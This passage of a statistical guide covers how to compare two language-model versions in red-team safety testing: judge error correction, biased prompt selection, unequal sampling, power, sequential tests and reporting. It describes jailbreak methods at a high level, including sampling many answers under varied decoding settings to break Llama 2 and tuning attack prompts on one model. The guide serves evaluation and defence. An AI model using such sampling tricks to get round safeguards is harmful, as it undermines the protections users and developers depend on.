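*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports far worse judge performance. Of 6,642 outputs that an initial judge had flagged, people rated only 1,437 as harmful. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each combination of model and attack, another well-known judge's accuracy on answers to unmodified requests ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another, where guessing would give 50%. These figures overstate the problem for a whole batch, because the sample left out every output that the initial judge had passed, including the plain refusals that are easiest to classify. Still, the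 variation in accuracy between models could bias a comparison. The study also found that judges could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong, so adding more judges does not reliably fix the errors.

The false-flag rate also varies between prompts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) examined the 20 prompts hardest to jailbreak on a small open model and found that almost all the flags on them were false, at about 1.4% of completions. As a model gets safer, false flags make up a growing share of all flags, and the measured rate won't fall below the false-flag rate.

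### Correcting for the judge

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, rearranging the flag-rate formula recovers the true rate:

α = (flag rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. In the example with flag rates of 0.46 and 0.60, it gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.6 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.6, both equal to 0.5. The developer has to estimate the error rates from human-labelled outputs, and the interval must account for the uncertainty in those estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives such an interval for a single model.

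Using a single estimate of the judge's error rates for both versions can widen a false gap between them, because dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies any uncorrected difference in judge error. In the same example, averaging the error rates gives a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23. The corrected rates are then 0.38 and 0.62, and the false gap grows from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. On biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. Both intervals were entirely below zero, wrongly favoring Qwen. Correcting with separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate. The judge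 was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers, with a TPR − FPR of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's quality did not differ significantly between them, yet the shared correction still produced a false difference of 8.9 points. A developer therefore can't justify a shared correction by finding no significant difference in judge quality.

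The formula also fails when the judge flags nothing, because it then estimates the true rate as zero or less no matter how many defects the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a transaction agent in which the judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. A version with no flagged outputs therefore needs human review as much as any other.

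#### Prediction-powered correction

Prediction-powered inference starts from the judge's result on the whole batch and adjusts it by the average error that people find in a random sample. Suppose that, in the running example, people label both versions' outputs on 50 randomly chosen prompts. They disagree with the judge on only one prompt, where the judge flagged only the old version and they consider both outputs harmless. In this sample, the judge therefore overstated the fall in harm by 1 in 50, or 2 percentage points, so the adjusted estimate is a fall of 3 points instead of 5.

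The adjustment in this example has a standard error of 2 points, slightly more than the 1.8 points for the original difference. PPI++, a refined version of the method, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts predict the human labels poorly. In Fiedler's biology data, PPI++ was the only method to get the direction right, although its estimate of +14.9 points was three times too large.

Arawjo examined what happens when researchers skip the correction because the judge agrees well with people. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In simulations of yes-or-no verdicts from a biased judge, tests at the 5% level had a false-positive rate of about 37% even when kappa was 0.81, which many researchers would call almost perfect. Kappa does not measure whether the disagreements between the judge and people favour one side,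 and a comparison depends on that.

Arawjo also gives an example using 860 real student essays on four topics. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The average scores from six language-model judges did (p = 0.0002), even though the judges' agreement with the raters on a random sample was "substantial" by the usual standard. After the prediction-powered correction, the p-value was 0.31. Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples of human labels, and 5% of them gave a significant result, which is the expected rate.

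Arawjo's rules for the human labels suit a red-team comparison well. The developer chooses the prompts at random, has people label both versions' outputs on each, and never uses those labels to tune the judge. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition, but that is too few when harm is rare. At a harm rate of 4%, only about one of 30 outputs is harmful. The labelled sample may then show no judge errors, in which case the method treats the judge as perfect. To guard against this, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled items for each version, one with a false flag and one with a miss.

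#### When people can read everything

The corrected result is no longer a count, so the exact intervals don't apply to it. Arawjo's package switches from the mid-p matched test to a corrected t-test for this reason. With only 200 prompts, it is simpler to have people label all 400 outputs without knowing which version produced them. The exact intervals then apply to the human labels. People make mistakes too, as the 18 changed labels in Timm and colleagues' review show, so a second reader should check at least the discordant prompts and a random sample of the rest.

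For a larger batch, people can read every flagged output and a random sample of the unflagged ones from each version, then weight the results to allow for the different sampling rates. Reading only the flagged outputs would remove false flags but leave the misses. In the running example, the new version has 192 unflagged outputs. If four were harmful, a random sample of 100 would miss all four about 5% of the time. So even if a sample of that size contains no harmful outputs, the new version could still have several missed cases, compared with only 8 flags in total.

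### Prompts chosen because the old version failed

Testers often build a red-team batch by saving prompts that break the current model, then later run the batch on its successor. This favours the new version even if nothing has improved.

Suppose two versions each fail on any given prompt with probability 0.3, independently, and the batch has 100 prompts. The old version fails on about 30, and the developer keeps only those. The new version fails on about 9 of the 30. The matched analysis then has 21 discordant prompts, all favouring the new version, which gives a p-value of about one in a million and a 95% interval for φ from 0 to 0.19, although the true value is 1. The new version alone would have failed on about 21 of the 70 discarded prompts, and these would have offset the 21 in its favour.

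Running the old version again on the saved prompts removes this error. Each version then fails on about 9 of the 30. The developer must use the fresh outputs and ignore those used to select the prompts.

Generating fresh outputs doesn't remove the bias from a batch that targets the old version's particular weaknesses. For example, suppose there are two equally common kinds of attack. The old version fails on the first kind with probability 0.9 and on the second with probability 0.1, and the new version does the reverse, so each fails half the time overall. If the developer saves the prompts that broke the old version, 90% of them will be of the first kind. In a fresh run on those prompts, the old version fails 82% of the time and the new one 18%. Successive versions usually share more weaknesses than this, which makes the bias smaller, but it still favours the new version.

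Automated attacks add to the bias because they reword a prompt until a particular model produces a harmful response. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, tuned on the model under test, from transfer attacks, tuned on another model. If the developer tunes prompts on the old version and then runs them on both, they are direct attacks on the old version but transfer attacks on the new one. A lower flag rate for the new version then shows that it resists attacks tuned on the old version, but after release attackers will tune their prompts on the new one.

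A fairer design runs the same attack procedure, with the same budget, against each version separately. The final prompts will differ, but the developer can still match the results by harmful request. The developer can also tune the prompts on a third model, or choose them by a rule that uses neither version's outputs. Any results on saved failures should be reported separately.

Published tests do select prompts this way. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes a set of difficult conversations that it based on cases its models at the time still handled imperfectly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, makes a similar point about another of the card's tests, which uses conversations where users had reported false statements. Testing on an existing model's failures should give any new model a small edge.

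#### Prompts that are not harmful

Some batches contain prompts that a model may properly answer. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "political activities" prompts from a published jailbreak study against the policy they were meant to test. Answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly acceptable. A judge that treats any helpful answer as harmful will flag both versions on such prompts.

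This pulls the batch-wide odds ratio towards 1. If the running example had 20 extra prompts of this kind, the counts would be 38 and 28 out of 220, and the odds ratio would rise from 0.42 to 0.70. The matched interval would not change, because the extra prompts are concordant. But if the old version wrongly refuses these prompts and the new one answers them, they become discordant, and the improvement is counted against the new version. Checking each prompt against the policy before running either version prevents these errors.

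### Unequal attempts and settings

Suppose both versions fail on every prompt with probability 0.05. If the developer samples the old version once per prompt and the new version ten times, and counts a prompt as failed when any sample fails, the expected failure rates are 5% and 40%. The odds ratio is then 12.7, even though the two versions are equally safe.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this mistake in a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. One attack searched for a text suffix that would defeat the model, collected one answer per prompt, and succeeded on 31% of prompts. The other used ordinary prompts but collected 392 answers to each, eight under each of 49 decoding settings (temperature and similar controls). A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking answer to each prompt for the judge, and this attack succeeded on 89% of prompts. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of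 success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 answers per prompt under every setting to find out whether the settings or the number of attempts made the difference. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. More randomness made some prompts less likely to succeed but gave many others a small chance where they previously had almost none, and a small chance per answer becomes a near certainty over enough attempts. In another test, sampling plain prompts 50 times at a high temperature succeeded against Llama 2 7B on 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, though with a different judge.

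Repeated attempts on a prompt also make a false flag more likely. At the 1.4% rate from *Escaping Alignment*, 100 independent attempts would produce at least one false flag 76% of the time. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relies on many samples had the highest success rate before correction for false flags and the lowest afterwards.

The number of attempts per prompt affects the result even when it is the same for both versions. Suppose one version fails with probability 0.02 on every prompt, and another fails with probability 0.2 on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest. With one attempt per prompt, both have an expected flag rate of 2%. With 50 attempts, the expected rates are 64% and 10%. The developer should choose the number that matches the threat, such as a single careless request or a persistent attacker.

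The system prompt, temperature and maximum answer length should also be the same for both versions. Timm and colleagues allowed some models up to 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer and others only 8,192, then checked whether the lower limit had cut answers short. They found that it may have done so in fewer than 0.1% of cases. If the new version will ship with different settings, the developer can test each version with the settings users will get, but the result then describes the whole product, not just the model.

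A developer who has kept every output and its settings can easily correct for unequal attempts by drawing one attempt at random for each prompt and version, under matching settings. The resulting counts suit the exact intervals. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing logs lacked the detail for this kind of reanalysis.

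## Setting the batch size and the decision rule in advance

After choosing the same judge, prompts and settings for both versions, the developer has to decide how many prompts to run and what result will count as an improvement. The exact guarantees assume that the developer makes both decisions before generating any output.

### Precision comes from flags

If the judge flags nothing from either version, the total-flags interval runs from 0 to infinity, whatever the batch size. The matched interval also runs from 0 to infinity when no prompt is discordant.

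A few flags help only a little. Suppose all t flags fall on the old version. In a large batch with equal numbers of outputs, each flag falls on the new version with probability ψ/(1 + ψ), so the probability that none does is 1/(1 + ψ)ᵗ. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives

upper limit = 0.025^(−1/t) − 1

The limit is 1.09 for five flags, 0.85 for six and 0.45 for ten. The whole interval can therefore fall below 1 only if there are at least six flags, however many prompts the developer runs. The same formula is exact for the matched interval at any batch size when t is the number of discordant prompts.

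If the running example's 26 flags had come from an enormous batch instead of 200 prompts, the interval would run from 0.17 to 1.07, hardly better than the actual 0.155 to 1.051. Harder prompts produce more flags per prompt, which narrows the interval, but the odds ratio then describes those harder prompts.

### How many flags, and how many prompts

Planning starts from the smallest improvement the developer wants to be able to detect, and from a target for power, usually 80%. The normal formula in SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, a manual page for a statistics package, gives the number of outputs per version when the two samples are separate. With p̄ as the average of the two flag rates, a two-sided 5% level and 80% power, it is approximately

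n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Detecting a fall in the flag rate from 4% to 2% takes about 1,140 outputs per version, or about 1,210 with Fisher's exact test, according to the approximation SAS uses. By the same approximation, a batch of 200 with true flag rates of 9% and 4% would show an improvement only 46% of the time, so the total-flags interval in the running example was likely to be inconclusive.

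Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per version. That is four times as many as a fall from 4% to 2% requires, but the expected number of flags is about 70 in both cases. When harm is rare, the required number of flags depends on the odds ratio and hardly at all on the flag rates. The figures in the table come from the normal formula and apply both to flags in a rare-harm comparison and to discordant prompts in a matched one.

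| True odds ratio | Flags, or discordant prompts, for 80% power | Prompts if 7% are discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 290 |
| 0.33 | 29 | 415 |
| 0.50 | 69 | 990 |
| 0.67 | 194 | 2,800 |
| 0.80 | 634 | 9,100 |

These figures are for independent prompts. If the prompts come in families and the claim is about new families, the developer should multiply the batch size by the design effect.

#### Exact power and its saw-tooth

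The exact power of the total-flags method is the sum of the probabilities of all pairs of counts (x for the new version and y for the old) whose interval lies on the correct side of 1. Each pair's probability is the product of the two versions' binomial probabilities.

Fay's *power2x2* documentation describes a function in the exact2x2 package that computes this sum. The function treats a two-sided test at 5% as a one-sided test at 2.5%.

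The power of the exact matched test does not rise smoothly with the number of discordant prompts. The next table shows this for a true φ of 1/3, with that number fixed at a range of values.

| Discordant prompts | Largest smaller count that excludes 1 | True error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 8 | 2.4% | 71% |
| 30 | 9 | 4.3% | 80% |
| 31 | 9 | 2.9% | 77% |
| 32 | 9 | 2.0% | 74% |
| 33 | 10 | 3.5% | 82% |
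| 34 | 10 | 2.4% | 79% |
| 35 | 11 | 4.1% | 86% |

While the cut-off stays at 9, each extra discordant prompt makes the rule stricter and lowers power. Power jumps when the cut-off moves to 10. A SAS example on late flights shows the same pattern: a one-sided test has 80.4% power with 119 flights, 76.2% with 122, and stays above 80% only from 130. In very small samples, an extra output can lower power whatever the true rates. Fay and Hunsberger give the example of adding a fifth output to one of two groups of four, using a one-sided Fisher test at the 2.5% level. The test still rejects only on the most extreme result, which is now less likely.

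A developer fixes the number of prompts, not the number of discordant ones, so the real power is an average over the rows of such a table. With 415 prompts, 7% of them discordant, it is about 73%. Reaching 80% takes about 480. The exact2x2 package can check such a plan:

```
powerPaired2x2(pb = 0.0525, pc = 0.0175, npairs = 480)
```

The two probabilities are guesses at the shares of prompts on which only one version fails. A poor guess affects power far more than the saw-tooth does. In the flights example, where the plan assumed 20% would be late, 119 flights give 92% power if the true figure is 18% and only 62% if it is 22%. It seems wise to plan for a somewhat smaller improvement than the developer hopes for.

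### Better, no worse, or safe

A release decision may depend on whether the new version is better than the old one, but an update that makes the model cheaper or more capable may be acceptable as long as it is not worse by more than a stated margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes this non-inferiority test for prediction models and uses a confidence limit to decide the result. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice and requires researchers to fix it before they see the data.

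| Claim | Requirement | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| The new version is better | Upper limit for the odds ratio below 1 | Total-flags: 1.05, not shown; matched: 0.75, shown |
| Its odds of harm are at most 25% higher | Upper limit for ψ below 1.25 | 1.05, shown |
| The versions are equivalent within 25% | Both limits for ψ between 0.8 and 1.25 | 0.155 to 1.05, not shown |
| The new version is safe enough | Upper limit for its own flag rate below a stated ceiling | 7.1% (one-sided 95%) |

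The total-flags interval in the running example does not show an improvement. It does rule out a 25% rise in the odds, but only because the observed flag rate fell so far. If the two versions were equally safe, ruling out a 25% rise with 80% power would take about 630 flags, or nearly 16,000 outputs from each version at a flag rate of 2%. Ruling out a doubling of the odds would take about 65 flags.

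An interval that contains 1 does not show that the versions are equal. The interval from the eight-output comparison, 0.0016 to 4.72, contains both 1 and a fourfold rise in the odds of harm. If the rule is to release the new version unless the interval shows harm, a smaller batch makes release more likely because its interval is wider. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives an example in which an update lowers a score by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that blocks the release only when the data show a loss beyond the tolerance lets the update through 56% of the time, compared with 0.08% for a rule that requires the data to exclude such a loss.

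Even the stricter rule can let the odds of harm build up over frequent updates. If each version may have 25% higher odds of harm than the last, five updates could triple them. *TAME* (2026), a study of systems that repeatedly improve themselves, found in simulations that comparing each candidate with the version it would replace protected performance only when the rule allowed no margin. A developer who uses a margin should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed reference version.

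### What a clean result establishes

When neither version has a flag, the odds ratio cannot be estimated, but each version's flag rate can still be bounded. After zero flags in n independent prompts, the one-sided 95% upper limit for the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 520 prompts, the size of the widely used public set AdvBench, Kaur gives a limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174. If both versions are clean on the same 520 prompts, two 97.5% limits together imply that their flag rates differ by at most 0.71 percentage points.

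A clean result on all 520 prompts is less reassuring the rarer the harm is. A model that produces harm on 1% of such prompts has a 0.5% chance of a clean result, while one that produces harm on 0.1% has a 59.4% chance. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 299 prompts at the 1% rate and about 3,000 at the 0.1% rate.

Kaur also measures how far a result should shift belief between a given harm rate and half that rate. At 1% against 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. At 0.1% against 0.05%, it favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, which is almost no evidence. A regulator who starts with even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay would need a clean result on about 915 prompts to justify release at the 1% rate, 9,200 at 0.1% and 92,000 at 0.01%.

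Kaur finds that, at a 1% harm rate, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single observed harm. This does not mean that a clean result can outweigh a failure. A model with a 1% harm rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts on average, so a single failure in that many also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1. One failure in 520 counts against the model only when the higher of the two rates is below about 0.27%.

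All of these figures assume that the prompts are approximately independent and the scoring rule is fixed. Related prompts make a clean result more likely at any harm rate. In an extreme case, where the 520 prompts form 52 families of ten and all prompts in a family always get the same verdict, a model with a 1% harm rate would have a clean result 59% of the time instead of 0.5%. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the batch, and to harm as the judge scores it. Kaur warns against counting the messages in an adaptive attack as separate trials, because an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial.

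### Why the size must be fixed

Each exact interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so a developer who recomputes the interval as results come in has several chances to get one that misses. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) states the general rule that confidence intervals are valid only when the sample size is fixed beforehand.

Checking the p-value repeatedly raises the matched test's false-positive rate. Suppose the versions are equally safe and the developer checks after every discordant prompt, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 or after 30 discordant prompts. The developer will wrongly find a difference 13.4% of the time, compared with 4.3% for a single test at 30 discordant prompts. With no upper limit on the number of prompts, a false finding would eventually be certain.

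Adding prompts only once raises the error rate less but still breaks the guarantee. If the developer tests at 20 discordant prompts, finds no difference, then collects ten more and tests all 30, the error rate rises from 4.1% to 6.5%. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2021) cites a survey in which more than 55% of psychologists admitted to adding data until the results looked good. Its simulations also confirm that Fisher's exact test loses its guarantee under this practice.

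Stopping a test early can make its p-value misleading, even when there is a good reason to stop. Turner and colleagues discuss SWEPIS, a medical trial that researchers stopped early because of harm to patients. The p-value that led them to stop was calculated for a sampling plan they had not followed, so it is hard to say how strong the evidence was. A developer who halts a red-team run because the new version looks alarming has the same problem, though stopping may well be the right decision.

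### Stopping early without losing the guarantee

Without a new method, the developer can run prompts until a preset number are discordant, say 35, or until the batch reaches a preset maximum size. This rule depends on how often the versions disagree, not on which one fails more often. If φ is the same for every prompt, or if the developer draws the prompts independently, the number of prompts on which only the new version fails is still binomial and the matched interval keeps its coverage. Unless the batch reaches its maximum size first, the plan also fixes the number of discordant prompts, which determines the interval's precision. The ordinary interval for a single flag rate would need adjusting, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) gives an exact one for sampling that continues until a preset number of events.

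A developer who wants to stop as soon as the evidence is strong needs a sequential method. Turner and colleagues use e-variables to test the hypothesis of no change. The developer keeps a running product that starts at 1 and multiplies it after each block of data by an e-variable, a factor whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, whenever the developer stops.

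Suppose the developer bets in advance that φ is 1/3, so that only the old version fails on three quarters of the discordant prompts. If nothing had changed, that share would be one half. Each discordant prompt that favours the new version therefore multiplies the stake by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each one that favours the old version multiplies it by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. In the running example, 12 prompts favour the new version and 2 favour the old, so a stake of 1 grows to 1.5¹² × 0.5², or about 32. That passes 20, so the developer can conclude that the new version is safer with an error rate of at most 5%. It falls short of 40, the threshold for 2.5%, although the fixed-size test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.006. The betting test requires stronger evidence because it lets the developer stop at any time. If φ really is 1/3, the stake takes roughly 30 discordant prompts on average to reach 40.

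*Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (Turner and Grünwald, 2022) extends the method from tests to intervals, including intervals for the odds ratio between two separate samples. These odds ratio intervals are one-sided. When the estimate is below 1, they give an upper limit but no useful lower one. A claim of improvement requires an upper limit, but the method does not use the pairing of prompts.

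Sequential methods can also reduce the number of human labels needed. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) have people label one prompt at a time until the evidence shows that an update has improved accuracy, worsened it, or changed it by less than a tolerance. An automated judge predicts the remaining labels and helps choose which prompt people should label next. The probability of a wrong decision stays within the chosen level no matter when labelling stops.

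Zhou and colleagues mainly find that people must keep labelling some prompts on which the judge is confident. The usual approach, which minimises the variance of the estimate, almost never selects these prompts. As a result, a rare label that contradicts the judge on one of them would move the estimate so far that the test can place only small bets, and evidence builds slowly. On updates of question-answering systems and of models taking MMLU-Pro, the new method needed fewer labels than every alternative they tried. Its guarantee covers the average change over a given pool of prompts, so for red teaming it would support a claim about the batch but not about new attacks.

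Comparing two similar models still takes many questions with any of these methods. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten model tests, notes that the tester may need almost the full set of questions before a valid rule allows stopping.

### Many harm categories

Developers usually report results by type of harm, and Anthropic's tests cover 16 policy areas. If the two versions don't differ in any area, and each of 16 independent tests has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false finding is 56%. Exact tests have true error rates below the nominal 5%, so the real chance is smaller, but it can still be far above 5%.

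Holm's method, which Sture Holm published in 1979, keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With four categories, the smallest must be at most 0.05/4, the next at most 0.05/3, then 0.05/2, then 0.05, and testing stops at the first failure. For p-values of 0.004, 0.013, 0.03 and 0.20, the first two pass and the third fails because 0.03 exceeds 0.025.

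The correction has to cover every comparison the developer made, including those left out of the final document. Chandrahas applied this to a published ranking of nine models. Readers would naturally look at the eight gaps between neighbours, but nine models make 36 pairs, and after correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps were not significant.

Holm's method does not directly give intervals. The simplest correction for intervals divides the 5% equally among the categories, so 16 categories need 99.7% intervals. A category then needs at least ten discordant prompts for its interval to exclude 1, even if they all go in the same direction, compared with six for a single comparison. Many categories in a typical batch will have fewer than ten.

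The right correction depends on the release rule. If every category must pass its own "no worse" test, no correction is necessary, because a version that is unacceptably worse in one category will pass that category's test at most 2.5% of the time. But this rule can have low power. If an acceptable version has an 80% chance of passing each of 16 independent tests, it will pass them all only 3% of the time. If the rule instead blocks a release only when some category shows harm, correcting for the number of categories widens the intervals and makes release easier. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* warns that this can increase the risk. A developer may do best to name two or three categories in advance as decisive and treat the others as descriptive.

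### What to report

Published results often omit the counts needed to compute any of these intervals. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. The model card for Claude 2 gives exact counts but mixes two units, prompts and answers. It reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640, so the rate per answer is unknown.

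For a comparison of two versions, the developer should publish:

- the number of prompts, the date the developer fixed it, and any rule for stopping early;
- all four cells of the matched table, for each category tested;
- both flag rates and the difference between them;
- the interval, its level, its method (exact or mid-p, total-flags or matched) and the odds ratio it describes;
- the margin or ceiling in the release rule, with the reason for choosing it;
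- the number of comparisons made and the correction applied;
- how the developer chose the prompts, and whether either version's outputs influenced the choice;
- the prompt families, with the discordant prompts in each;
- the number of attempts per prompt and the settings for each version;
- the judge's error rates on each version, with the number of human labels behind them.
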